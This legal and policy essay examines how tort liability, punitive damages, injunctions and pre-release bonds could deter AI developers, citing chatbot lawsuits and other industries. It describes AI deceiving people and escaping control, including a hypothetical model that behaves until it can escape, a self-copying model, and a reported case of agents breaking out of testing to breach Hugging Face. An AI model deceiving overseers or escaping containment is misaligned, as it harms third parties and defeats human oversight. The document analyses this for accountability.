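The jury would need an estimate of N, and Weil suggests basing it on tests of the model. For each route to a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model could follow it, and another the chance that it would do so if it could. If these were 2 percent and 0.5 percent, the chance of a catastrophe by that route would be 0.01 percent. Adding up the expected harm from the routes tested gives a minimum, since testers will miss some.

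The jury would have to judge the risk from what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the model. Weil says the estimate should not rise just because an incident happened later, although how the model failed may show what the developer should have noticed. Jurors who have just heard from a hundred injured people may find that distinction hard to apply.

Each side would hire experts, whose estimates could differ enormously. Weil is not very worried about this, because if juries were not biased in either direction, random mistakes would leave a developer's expected payment about right. But mistakes about tiny probabilities do not cancel out as easily. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 0.01 percent, and half of all juries believe an expert who says 0.001 percent while the rest believe one who says 0.1 percent. With a 20 percent chance of an incident, the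 awards would be $500 million and $50 billion. The average is about $25 billion, five times the correct amount.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of ways an AI system could be dangerous. A fixed formula would raise punitive damages for each item that applied. Weil objects that many items have no clear yes-or-no answer and that giving them equal weight is arbitrary. Still, he would welcome a formula with easier inputs than his own if researchers could find a good one. A legislature could then require juries to use it.

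Weil's best reply is that regulators also have to estimate these risks, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be, and that they have to do it earlier, before any failure has shown how the model behaves. That is true, but a regulator can require a cheap safeguard after finding only that a risk is serious. Weil's method sets damages in proportion to the estimate, so a tenfold error in the estimate produces a tenfold error in the award.

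### Hidden and missing warnings

A developer could also try to prevent the warning incidents without making the model safer. It might add a filter that catches clumsy deception, leaving a model that deceives people only when it is likely to succeed.

The formula partly prevents this. If the filter cuts the chance of the $50 million incident from 20 percent to 1 percent but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, the punitive damages rise from $5 billion to $100 billion. The developer still expects to pay $1 billion in punitive damages, so in theory it saves only on ordinary compensation. In practice, if the developer can pay at most $10 billion, its expected punitive damages would fall to $100 million, giving it a reason to spend up to $900 million on the filter even though the public would be no safer from catastrophe. If the filter prevented every incident, the developer would expect to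 pay nothing.

EP and EA only divide N among the different kinds of incident. They cannot raise the total that a developer can pay, so they help less than they may seem to. Weil acknowledges that developers might eliminate warning incidents without solving the underlying problem.

Some catastrophes may come without warning. A system that understands its situation might behave perfectly until it can escape human control, and the first successful attempt to use a published model to make a pathogen could start a pandemic. Weil thinks many dangerous systems would reveal themselves earlier, because they have narrow goals, act too soon or try to take over and fail, though he does not claim to know how common this would be. If warning incidents turn out to be unlikely, he would consider requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies must.

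A close call also produces no damages if nobody is hurt. If engineers catch a model copying itself to an outside server and shut it down before it does harm, there may be no one to bring a claim, even though the incident could be better evidence of catastrophic risk than the clinical trial.

### Injunctions against threatened harm

Injunctions seem well suited to irreversible harm because courts grant them when money would be an inadequate remedy, and claimants can seek them before any injury occurs.

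A low probability of harm makes it difficult to get a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the case. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups sought to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar, which they said could injure whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely and not merely possible. A 0.01 percent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe fails that test, although its expected harm is $1 billion.

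In 2008, two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop American involvement in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared that it would create a black hole that would destroy the world. The court dismissed the case, and in 2010 an appeals court described the alleged injury as a speculative fear. Physicists had good reasons to think the collider was safe. In contrast, as Weil notes, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their statement would make a claim against an AI developer harder to dismiss as fantasy, but it concerns AI in general, so it is weak evidence about the danger of a particular release.

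A private claimant must also usually put up money to cover the defendant's losses in case the injunction proves to be a mistake. If the injunction delayed a model and cost the developer $300 million, few people could put up that much unless the judge reduced the amount.

Injunctions are most useful against a single identifiable act, such as publishing a model's weights, if someone outside the company learns about the plan in time. An order that a model must never help anyone make a weapon is much harder to obey, because the developer must rely on training and filters that may not work. A court could also order a developer to withdraw a model from its servers after a warning incident. By then the claimant in the clinical-trial case, for example, would have real evidence that the system deceives people.

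### Collateral posted before release

A bond posted before release could penalise a developer for taking an unacceptable risk, without waiting for harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) proposes such a bond for developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human cognitive work). An independent custodian would hold the money, or the developer would raise it through a catastrophe bond. The developer would get it back after a safe release, but would lose it for releasing a model without independent safety certification, even if nothing went wrong.

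Tan argues that fear of a catastrophe does not slow such a race. Suppose two developers can each release a system with a 90 percent chance of being safe. The first to release pays $50 billion and wins $500 billion if the system is safe, while the second gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, each loses $10 trillion. The first developer expects to lose $600 billion and the second $1 trillion, so each would choose to go first. If the catastrophe cost each developer $100 trillion, going first would still be $400 billion better, because both bear the same catastrophic risk whoever releases the system.

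This result assumes that the rival will release an equally risky system if the developer waits. If waiting made a catastrophe less likely, its size would matter again. Tan also discusses a model from the RAND Corporation in which developers can settle on cooperation before a race begins, provided the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

Collateral changes the calculation because only the developer that releases the system can lose it. In Tan's equation, the developer loses the collateral only if the system turns out to be unsafe, so it would have to be $4 trillion to offset a $400 billion advantage. His general rule sets collateral at twice the catastrophe's cost to each developer, or $20 trillion here, which he accepts is impossible. But under the trigger he describes, a developer that released a system without certification would be certain to lose its collateral,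 so slightly more than $400 billion would be enough, though that is still far more than most companies could afford. Tan expects smaller amounts to help somewhat, especially against disasters that society would survive, but warns that a developer might treat the loss as a reasonable price for winning.

He is also sceptical that warning incidents would slow the race by themselves. If each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a frightening incident may even make it hurry to stop the rival from getting there first. Weil's punitive damages would change this somewhat by making the company responsible for the incident pay. But in Tan's race, the expected harm to the two developers alone is $2 trillion, which no company could pay after a clinical trial went wrong.

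Collateral does not depend on a warning incident, an injured claimant or a court that survives the disaster. But it requires someone to decide before release whether a model is safe enough to certify, and that person would need much the same estimate of catastrophic risk that Weil wants a jury to make.

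## What lawsuits and investigations against AI developers have done so far

Most injury claims against AI developers concern suicides, killings and delusions that claimants blank on chatbots, which are far smaller harms than the catastrophes that worry Weil and Tan. These claims have led to few findings so far. A complaint gives one side's account. When a developer asks a court to dismiss it, the judge assumes that the account is true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. A claim that survives this stage may cost the developer a great deal in legal fees, but at that point no court has decided whether the chatbot hurt anyone.

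### The Garcia ruling and a win for OpenAI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company's Character.AI service lets people chat with invented characters. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida dismissed part of her case but let the rest proceed, including her claims for negligence and failure to warn, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*. The company had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold that the output was speech.

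Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling made the chatbot a product. The National Law Review says it did, because Garcia's claims focused on particular design features. Arnold & Porter, writing from the defense side, says the question remained open. The judge let product liability claims about the chatbot's design go ahead, but she ruled before either side had presented evidence, and her decision does not bind other courts. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026 without publishing its terms, so other developers cannot use it to estimate what such a death would cost them.

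A Georgia court reached the merits in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case, and ruled for OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, faced accusations of embezzlement. In May 2025 the judge found, among other things, that Walters had not shown negligence. Walters had argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a system that it knew made mistakes. The judge said this would amount to strict liability. The ruling supports Weil's prediction that courts will hesitate to call a release negligent in itself, but the case is a weak test because the journalist soon recognised the statement as false.

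### Raine and the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family when he told it about his distress. Seven more suits followed in November, according to Batt and Dinçer's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025). Batt and Dinçer both work for an organisation that represents claimants against OpenAI.

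In February 2026 a San Francisco court put twelve cases under one coordinated proceeding. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), left at least one other suit for a later decision. Coordination does not decide whether the families are right. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of the cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In four, the plaintiffs use a criminal statute as the standard of care, arguing that OpenAI was negligent because it violated California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The word "deliberately" makes this argument difficult, because skipping a safety test may be careless but is hard to describe as deliberate help.

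OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, which would take it outside products liability if the court agreed. Developers may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. According to the National Law Review, this is highly unlikely to work because the claimants are attacking the chatbot's design. Arnold & Porter notes that even if those defenses fail, developers can still contest duty, injury and causation. In December 2025, for example, a federal court in New York dismissed claims that a gambling app was addictive because New York law required a physical injury.

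Two of the claimants who sued in October 2026, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, would have that difficulty in New York if they could prove only psychological harm. They allege that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them. It also represents the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide after what it describes as months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. Because his family sued in San Francisco, they will not have to enforce a Lebanese judgment in the United States, but they still have to prove that the conversations caused his death.

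By 1 December 2026 the families were still litigating in San Francisco, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes.

### A death that resembles the medicines example

Another suit from October 2026 resembles the imaginary case of the chatbot that told a user she could take two drugs together. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February after stopping her seizure medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned day by day how she would reduce her medication and urged her not to tell her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports the allegations. OpenAI has contested them but had not yet answered them in court.

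The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and should have built one here. They cite OpenAI's published rules for its models, which do not let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text but give less authority to the guidance on regulated medical advice. This is an easy way to prove that a precaution was feasible, because it relies on a public document. OpenAI could reply that a firm limit would stop the model from answering harmless questions about medicines, which is Ramakrishnan's worry about over-cautious models.

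Causation may be harder to prove. The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also kill patients who take their medication. The complaint alleges the drug level in her body was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. A jury would have to decide how likely she would have been to survive on her full dose, and whether she would have stopped taking it anyway.

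### When a user kills someone else

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate has sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his delusions and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). Adams had no reason to protect herself from the chatbot. Soelberg's estate brought a separate suit in federal court.

In April 2026, the federal judge refused OpenAI's request to end the son's case because of the mother's. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that encouraging harm to others and encouraging self-harm are not necessarily the same question. The ruling concerned which courts may hear the claims, so it is not evidence about what ChatGPT did. Because of the ruling, OpenAI must defend its treatment of the same user in two separate cases,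 one over each death.

The families of people killed or injured in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 rely on a different duty. Michigan Public (2026) reports that their seven suits accuse OpenAI of failing to tell the authorities about the attacker after flagging her account for "gun violence activity and planning". In November OpenAI told the court that it should not owe a psychotherapist's duty to warn of violent threats, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026). That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court required therapists to take reasonable care to protect people whom a patient threatens.

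OpenAI's monitoring produced the families' best evidence. A developer that never looked for violent users would have no flags for plaintiffs to cite. If courts impose a duty to warn only on developers that find a threat, they will make monitoring legally risky, much as Ramakrishnan fears will happen with safety tests. Courts could avoid this by also treating a failure to monitor as careless, but developers would then read and report far more private conversations.

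OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it cannot be liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

### Suits by nine states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 28 September its Attorney General asked a court to temporarily stop the company from developing its technology further. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports large identical passages in the complaints from the eight states, which share the same lawyers.

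The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The complaints say the products encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice, and damaged critical thinking. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. These are allegations too, but the states' cases are easier to prove than the families'. In a consumer-protection case, a state can usually win by proving that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, without proving that the chatbot caused any particular death.

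The possible penalties are also larger. Arizona's consumer fraud law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, the maximum would be $1 billion, a thousand times the ceiling in California's frontier AI act. Courts have discretion over both the count and the amount, so the actual penalty could be far lower.

OpenAI will also find it harder to avoid liability entirely because the cases are in nine separate courts. If each state had a 20 percent chance of winning and the results were independent, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one would win. The true figure would be lower because the cases share most of their facts and arguments.

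These suits are limited as a way to enforce safety because they rest on a duty not to mislead. A developer can be punished for claiming that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, but it can comply either by making the chatbot safer or by making fewer claims. A state that wants a safer chatbot has to ask for it in an injunction or a settlement.

### How large the payments could be

Lawsuits against social media companies give a rough idea of the amounts at stake. In March 2026 a jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube. Meta, with annual revenue of around $200 billion, takes in $6 million about every 16 minutes. But if each of the roughly 10,000 injury cases Hilbert counted led to an award of that size, the total would be $60 billion, and even a tenth of that would be a significant expense for the companies.

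OpenAI faces far fewer cases. At $6 million each, the twelve cases in the coordinated proceeding would cost it $72 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much in less than a day and a half, and one with $70 billion in about nine hours. A jury might award nothing for the death of a child, or much more than $6 million, particularly if it added punitive damages. For individual claims to put real pressure on OpenAI, awards or the number of claimants would have to grow a great deal.

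Meta also settled with the states in August 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix suggest that this may have made the attorneys general more eager to sue technology companies. Many of the claims against OpenAI resemble those against Meta. A developer following the Meta litigation would have learned more from the states' persistence than from the $6 million.

### Safety changes after the lawsuits

Character Technologies and OpenAI both changed their products after families sued.

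| Date | Change | Lawsuits by then | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces tighter limits for minors and reminders of time spent | Garcia's, the same week | Press coverage of her son's death |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s | Garcia's, and one by Texas families days earlier | An investigation by the Texas Attorney General |
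| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Raine, a month earlier | A federal inquiry into companion chatbots and a Senate hearing |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Garcia's and several others | California's companion-chatbot law, a federal bill and questions from regulators |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from its consumer app | Raine and the suits of November 2025 | Newer models and few remaining users |

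The timing suggests that lawsuits may have prompted these changes, particularly the parental controls, which OpenAI announced within days of the Raine suit. But a child's death can lead to a lawsuit, news stories and a legislative hearing in the same month, so the timing cannot show which of them led the company to act. Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia both testified to the Senate in September 2025. Their lawsuits may have influenced developers more by attracting politicians' attention than by threatening damages.

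In October 2025, Meta announced controls over teenagers' chats with its AI characters, after Reuters exposed the company's internal rules for chatbots. That suggests publicity alone can lead to similar measures.

The removal of GPT-4o is even harder to attribute to the lawsuits. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, before the Raines sued, then brought it back for paying customers who missed it. When OpenAI finally withdrew the model, it said only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The lawsuits gave OpenAI a reason to remove the model, but by then it also stood to lose very few customers by doing so.

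A company may hesitate to fix a product if claimants can use the repair as proof that the old version was dangerous. American courts generally forbid such evidence in negligence cases, but California's highest court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's rule does not apply to strict products liability. OpenAI therefore risks having the families' lawyers show a jury its later safeguards. It introduced them anyway, perhaps because leaving the danger in place would have exposed it to more claims.

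### One intrusion from duty to sanction

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The basic facts are largely undisputed, unlike in the chatbot cases, because OpenAI has admitted that the incident was serious. The incident shows how a clear wrong can fail to produce a damages claim.

OpenAI owed a general duty to take reasonable care when testing its agents. If Hugging Face's only loss was the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, it probably cannot recover that cost in negligence, because it is pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would help Hugging Face prove carelessness but would not make pure economic loss recoverable.

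California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act fills part of the gap. It imposes a separate duty not to enter someone else's computer "knowingly and without permission", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The computer's owner can recover the reasonable cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything. If the checks and repairs cost $3 million, the bill would equal less than 25 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $70 billion a year.

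California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Hugging Face indicated it would not take legal action, and that Nvidia then agreed to buy the company. Nvidia has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers, which are among its largest customers. The chance of OpenAI paying compensation therefore depended on one victim's plans and had little to do with the strength of the evidence.

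Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that says no AI agent has hacked it as far as it knows, sued OpenAI over the incident on 29 September. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants enforce other laws, including criminal ones, if they have lost money or property. To meet that requirement, LASST says it had to divert staff and resources to deal with the incident. That argument has some support from *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's highest court accepted that an organisation can lose money in this way, provided it did not spend the money on the lawsuit.

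A private claimant cannot get damages under the Unfair Competition Law, so LASST is asking for an injunction. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the injunction would bar OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers, or causing others to access them, without authorisation. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

| Step | Hugging Face |
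|---|---|
| Primary duty | Reasonable care in testing; not to enter computers knowingly and without permission |
| Measurable loss | The cost of investigating and repairing its systems |
| Who can claim that loss | Hugging Face, which indicated that it would not sue |
| Who sued over the breach | LASST, for an injunction |
| Main legal obstacles | Pure economic loss in negligence; knowledge under the computer-access law |

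### Whether anyone knew

Much of LASST's case is likely to depend on the word "knowingly". The complaint alleges that the agents knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It says OpenAI switched off cyber guardrails and gave the agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

LASST could try to attribute the agents' knowledge to OpenAI, as courts attribute an employee's knowledge to an employer. But an AI system is not a legal person, and courts have no settled way to decide what it knows. The more conventional claim, about employees, would require LASST to show that somebody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, or believed it was very likely and avoided finding out.

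LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which bars the defense that an AI acted autonomously. This helps if OpenAI blames its agents, but does not clearly help if OpenAI says that no employee knew about the intrusion, because LASST has to prove knowledge as part of its case.

Federal law has a similar limit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over certain intentional intrusions if they lose at least $5,000, but it excludes claims for negligent software design. That exclusion may cover claims that a developer carelessly built or tested an agent.

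Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed intrusions by their agents. Anthropic said in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. A configuration mistake is good evidence of carelessness but not of knowledge, so the breached organisations would face the same two obstacles as Hugging Face.

In Australia, an AI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Under the federal Criminal Code, prosecutors must prove that an intruder meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Unlike American computer-misuse law, the Code allows a court to attribute that intention to a company because of its culture, for instance if the company tolerated such breaches. Prosecutors could therefore rely on how the developer ran its tests, without having to identify a guilty employee.

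Repeated incidents should make it easier everywhere to prove that a developer knew of the risk. Lotz refers to reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of troublesome behaviour by agents. A developer might plausibly claim surprise after the first intrusion, but after several, its managers have read the incident reports, and running the same kind of test with the same weak barriers looks more like willful blindness. This gives developers some reason to improve their barriers after an incident, but also a reason to write vague incident reports.

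### What investigators can impose

An official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach does not explain why the FTC opened it. The FTC can demand documents without waiting for a customer to be injured, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. More often it obtains an order governing the company's future conduct, and can seek civil penalties if the company breaks it.

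That same month, Senator Josh Hawley opened a congressional inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. Congress can demand testimony and publish what it finds, but it cannot award damages or fine a developer. Its findings could help claimants who lack evidence and encourage legislators to create a duty that fits the incident better.

Australian investigators could seek stronger penalties if an agent had collected patients' data. The maximum penalty for a company that seriously breaches the country's privacy law is at least A$50 million. If an agent entered the Medicare portal without collecting anyone's personal information, there might be no breach of that law.

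Bernard and Hendrix report that the state complaints of 14 October also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and that Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. The incident gave its direct victim only a modest claim, but it may cost OpenAI more under consumer-protection law, where liability depends on whether the company told the public the truth about its safety.

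### Whether the pauses owed anything to liability

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a much wider pause, after the public learned that its agents had also probed US government websites. LASST's lawsuit cannot have caused any of these pauses because it came later, on 29 September. According to California Political Review, it appears to be the first suit against OpenAI over Hugging Face.

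The prospect of a suit could still have influenced them, but having to compensate Hugging Face would have given them little financial reason to stop. A developer with annual revenue of $70 billion takes in about $2.7 billion in two weeks. If a two-week pause cost it even 1 percent of that, it would lose $27 million, nine times the assumed $3 million repair bill.

The next incident might be much more expensive. An agent that disabled a hospital's computers could injure people, and the rule against recovering purely economic losses would not bar their claims. A developer that had continued training after a known escape would have trouble denying that it understood the risk, and a jury could consider punitive damages. A careful lawyer would have advised pausing training for this reason alone.

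Engineers and security staff would have given the same advice for reasons unrelated to litigation. OpenAI's managers also had to consider the government websites, the FTC and the company's reputation, and some presumably wanted to avoid hurting people. The timing fits public and government pressure better than litigation, since the widest pause followed the news about government sites, not a court filing. Internal messages might show how much weight the managers gave liability, but any discussion with the company's lawyers would probably be privileged.

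## Evidence on deterrence from other industries

Character Technologies and OpenAI made their chatbots safer after families sued, but publicity and political pressure could also explain the changes. Other industries offer clearer evidence because they have more companies and longer records. When a court or legislature changes liability for some hospitals or factories but not others, researchers can compare how the two groups behave afterwards.

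In *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, Schwartz (1994) reviewed research on car accidents, workplace injuries, medical malpractice and defective products. He concluded that tort law prevents some accidents, though less reliably than economists' models imply. Later work has not settled the question. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal where law professors review new scholarship, called the answer so far "maddeningly inconclusive".

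### Individuals who might be sued

Accident rates depend on technology, insurance and conscience as well as on the law. Another Jotwell reviewer argues that researchers therefore have to run experiments to isolate the effect of liability.

In *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (2012), Cardi, Penfield and Yoon gave more than 700 first-year law students short descriptions of risky conduct and asked how likely they would be to engage in it. The legal consequences varied between groups. The threat of criminal punishment made students much less willing to take the risks, but the threat of a tort suit made no significant difference.

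The students risked nothing by giving a careless answer, and what people say in a survey can differ from what they do. They also answered for themselves, whereas a company has lawyers who remind its managers of the cost of a lawsuit. The experiment is more relevant to proposals to make executives personally liable. If executives react as the students did, they would worry more about being prosecuted than about being sued.

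*Incentivized Torts* (Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard, 2021) reports laboratory experiments, with real payments and over 200 participants, on liability rules that apply when several people may have caused one injury. It found that such rules can encourage harmful behaviour. Suppose a practice does $100 million of harm whether one company follows it or five do, and each company gains $30 million from it. A company acting alone would pay $100 million in damages, so it would abstain. If all five act and split the damages, each pays $20 million and keeps $10 million. In the experiments, some participants were as likely to do harm under these rules as with no liability.

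A laboratory game is weak evidence of how company boards make decisions. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about dividing damages among AI developers by market share, because a developer may feel reassured that its competitors are doing the same thing.

### Hospitals after caps on damages

Many American states cap the damages a patient can recover for pain and suffering caused by medical malpractice. If liability makes hospitals careful, patient safety should decline after a state adopts such a cap.

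*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that caps on damages were associated with more preventable injuries in hospitals. An early version, whose abstract the consumer group Public Citizen published, covered five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005. The researchers compared the change in safety in those states with the change in states whose law stayed the same (difference-in-differences). They measured safety with a standard set of indicators that count adverse events during hospital stays, such as infections after surgery.

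Zabinski and Black's published results concern non-fatal events. Deaths did not rise, according to Relias Media, which publishes news for hospital managers. The indicators come from hospital records, so a change in how staff record complications could look like a change in safety. Five states are also a small group, and other events there at about the same time could affect the comparison.

This is nevertheless some of the best evidence that tort law deters carelessness. The caps reduced only one part of the damages, yet safety still seems to have declined. Insurance usually pays the damages for doctors, so the effect probably works through hospital managers, insurers and concern for reputation as well as through doctors' own money. However, hospitals treat thousands of similar patients and can learn from each mistake, while a developer deciding whether to release a new kind of model has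 much less to learn from.

### Parent companies and polluting subsidiaries

American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, sometimes decades later. The clean-ups cost $43 million on average, and some polluters go bankrupt before they pay. Until 1998, some federal appeals courts also made a parent company pay if it controlled, or could have controlled, the subsidiary that caused the pollution. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent has to pay as an operator only if it directly operated the polluting facility.

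The ruling changed little in regions where courts already used a narrow test, so Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used plants there as a comparison. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased the toxic waste they put into the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others.

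The plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their equipment and processes. They did not produce more goods or employ more people. Akey and Appel also found that the effects were concentrated among subsidiaries with weaker finances. The theory of judgment-proof companies predicts this, since a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay. The increase in pollution also came mainly from companies whose executive pay rewarded risk-taking.

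The comparison is strong because the same parent company often owned plants in both kinds of region. Its main weakness is that it depends on the two kinds of region otherwise following similar trends, and on factories reporting their own emissions accurately. It also measures what happened when one source of payment became harder to collect from, so it doesn't show how much these factories would pollute with no liability.

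### Oil drillers who had to buy insurance

Small oil companies can do more damage to groundwater than they can pay for. In 2001, Texas began requiring drillers to arrange coverage for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based the price partly on each driller's finances and safety record.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the state's records to compare small drillers, which had the most to gain from bankruptcy, with large ones. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) charts violations of water-protection rules in the two years before and after the change. Violations by small drillers fell noticeably, while those by large drillers barely changed.

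Part of the improvement came from companies leaving the industry. In an online appendix, Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the share of companies that left by 4.5 to 5.8 percentage points, from a baseline of about 10 to 12 percent. The companies that left included those with the worst environmental records. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive wells stopped producing, but their oil may have been worth less than the damage they did.

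This partly answers Shavell's objection that such requirements shut out companies that should be allowed to operate. Many of the companies that left the market in Texas seem to have been the ones society could best do without. But the study covers only one state and one rule. Large companies were also drilling for the same oil and could replace the small ones, whereas a frontier developer that left the market would be harder to replace.

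Companies can also avoid the cost of cleaning up a well by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells earning little money often pass to companies with lower revenue. The wells keep producing about as much as similar wells, but the new owners are less likely to seal them when production ends. Sealing typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, and the United States has an estimated 2.1 million unsealed abandoned wells.

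Bonds would prevent this if they covered the cost, but Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, found that they fell short of the average cost of sealing an abandoned well in 11 of the 13 states studied. In Texas, 22,604 wells did not comply with state rules in August 2025, up from 19,090 a year earlier, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Oilfield Cleanup Program Annual Report* (2025). The number in 2004 was 22,119, although Texas had about 79,000 fewer wells then. Like the drillers, an AI developer could sell an old, risky model to a company with few assets, and a bond would have to stay with the model to prevent that.

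### DuPont and the 33-year delay

DuPont, a large, solvent chemical company, began using PFOA, also known as C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia in 1951. By 1984 it knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood, and it had just found the chemical in local drinking water. In May that year, executives considered whether to stop using PFOA, reduce emissions or carry on as before. They chose to carry on, and the company more than doubled production.

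In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used thousands of internal documents that emerged in later lawsuits to estimate whether polluting was the profitable choice. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, for a total of $18.8 million in 1984 money. Their deliberately low estimate of the harm, which counted only six diseases among 70,000 people living nearby, was $369 million, so society would clearly have been better off with the incinerator.

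It was a less obvious bargain for DuPont, because the company would not have to pay for decades and could earn interest on the money in the meantime. Shapira and Zingales used an interest rate of 9.8 percent, the return on safe government debt in 1984, and valued everything DuPont later paid at around $100 million in 1984 money. Applying that rate to each payment gives roughly the same total.

| What DuPont paid for | Year | Amount | Value in 1984 |
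|---|---|---|---|
| State fine | 1997 | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Settlement over drinking water | 2005 | $107 million | $15 million |
| Health study and medical monitoring | 2005 | $350 million | $49 million |
| Federal settlement for failing to report risks | 2005 | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| Settlement of about 3,500 injury claims | 2017 | $671 million | $31 million |
| Total | | $1.14 billion | $97 million |

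The largest payment came last and was worth less in 1984 than the health study. If DuPont had been certain it would have to pay, spending $18.8 million on the incinerator to avoid $100 million would have made sense. But the incinerator would have lost the company money if the chance of being caught was below 19 percent. If the same $1.14 billion had been due in 1989, it would have been worth about $717 million in 1984, and a chance of being caught of just under 3 percent would have justified the incinerator.

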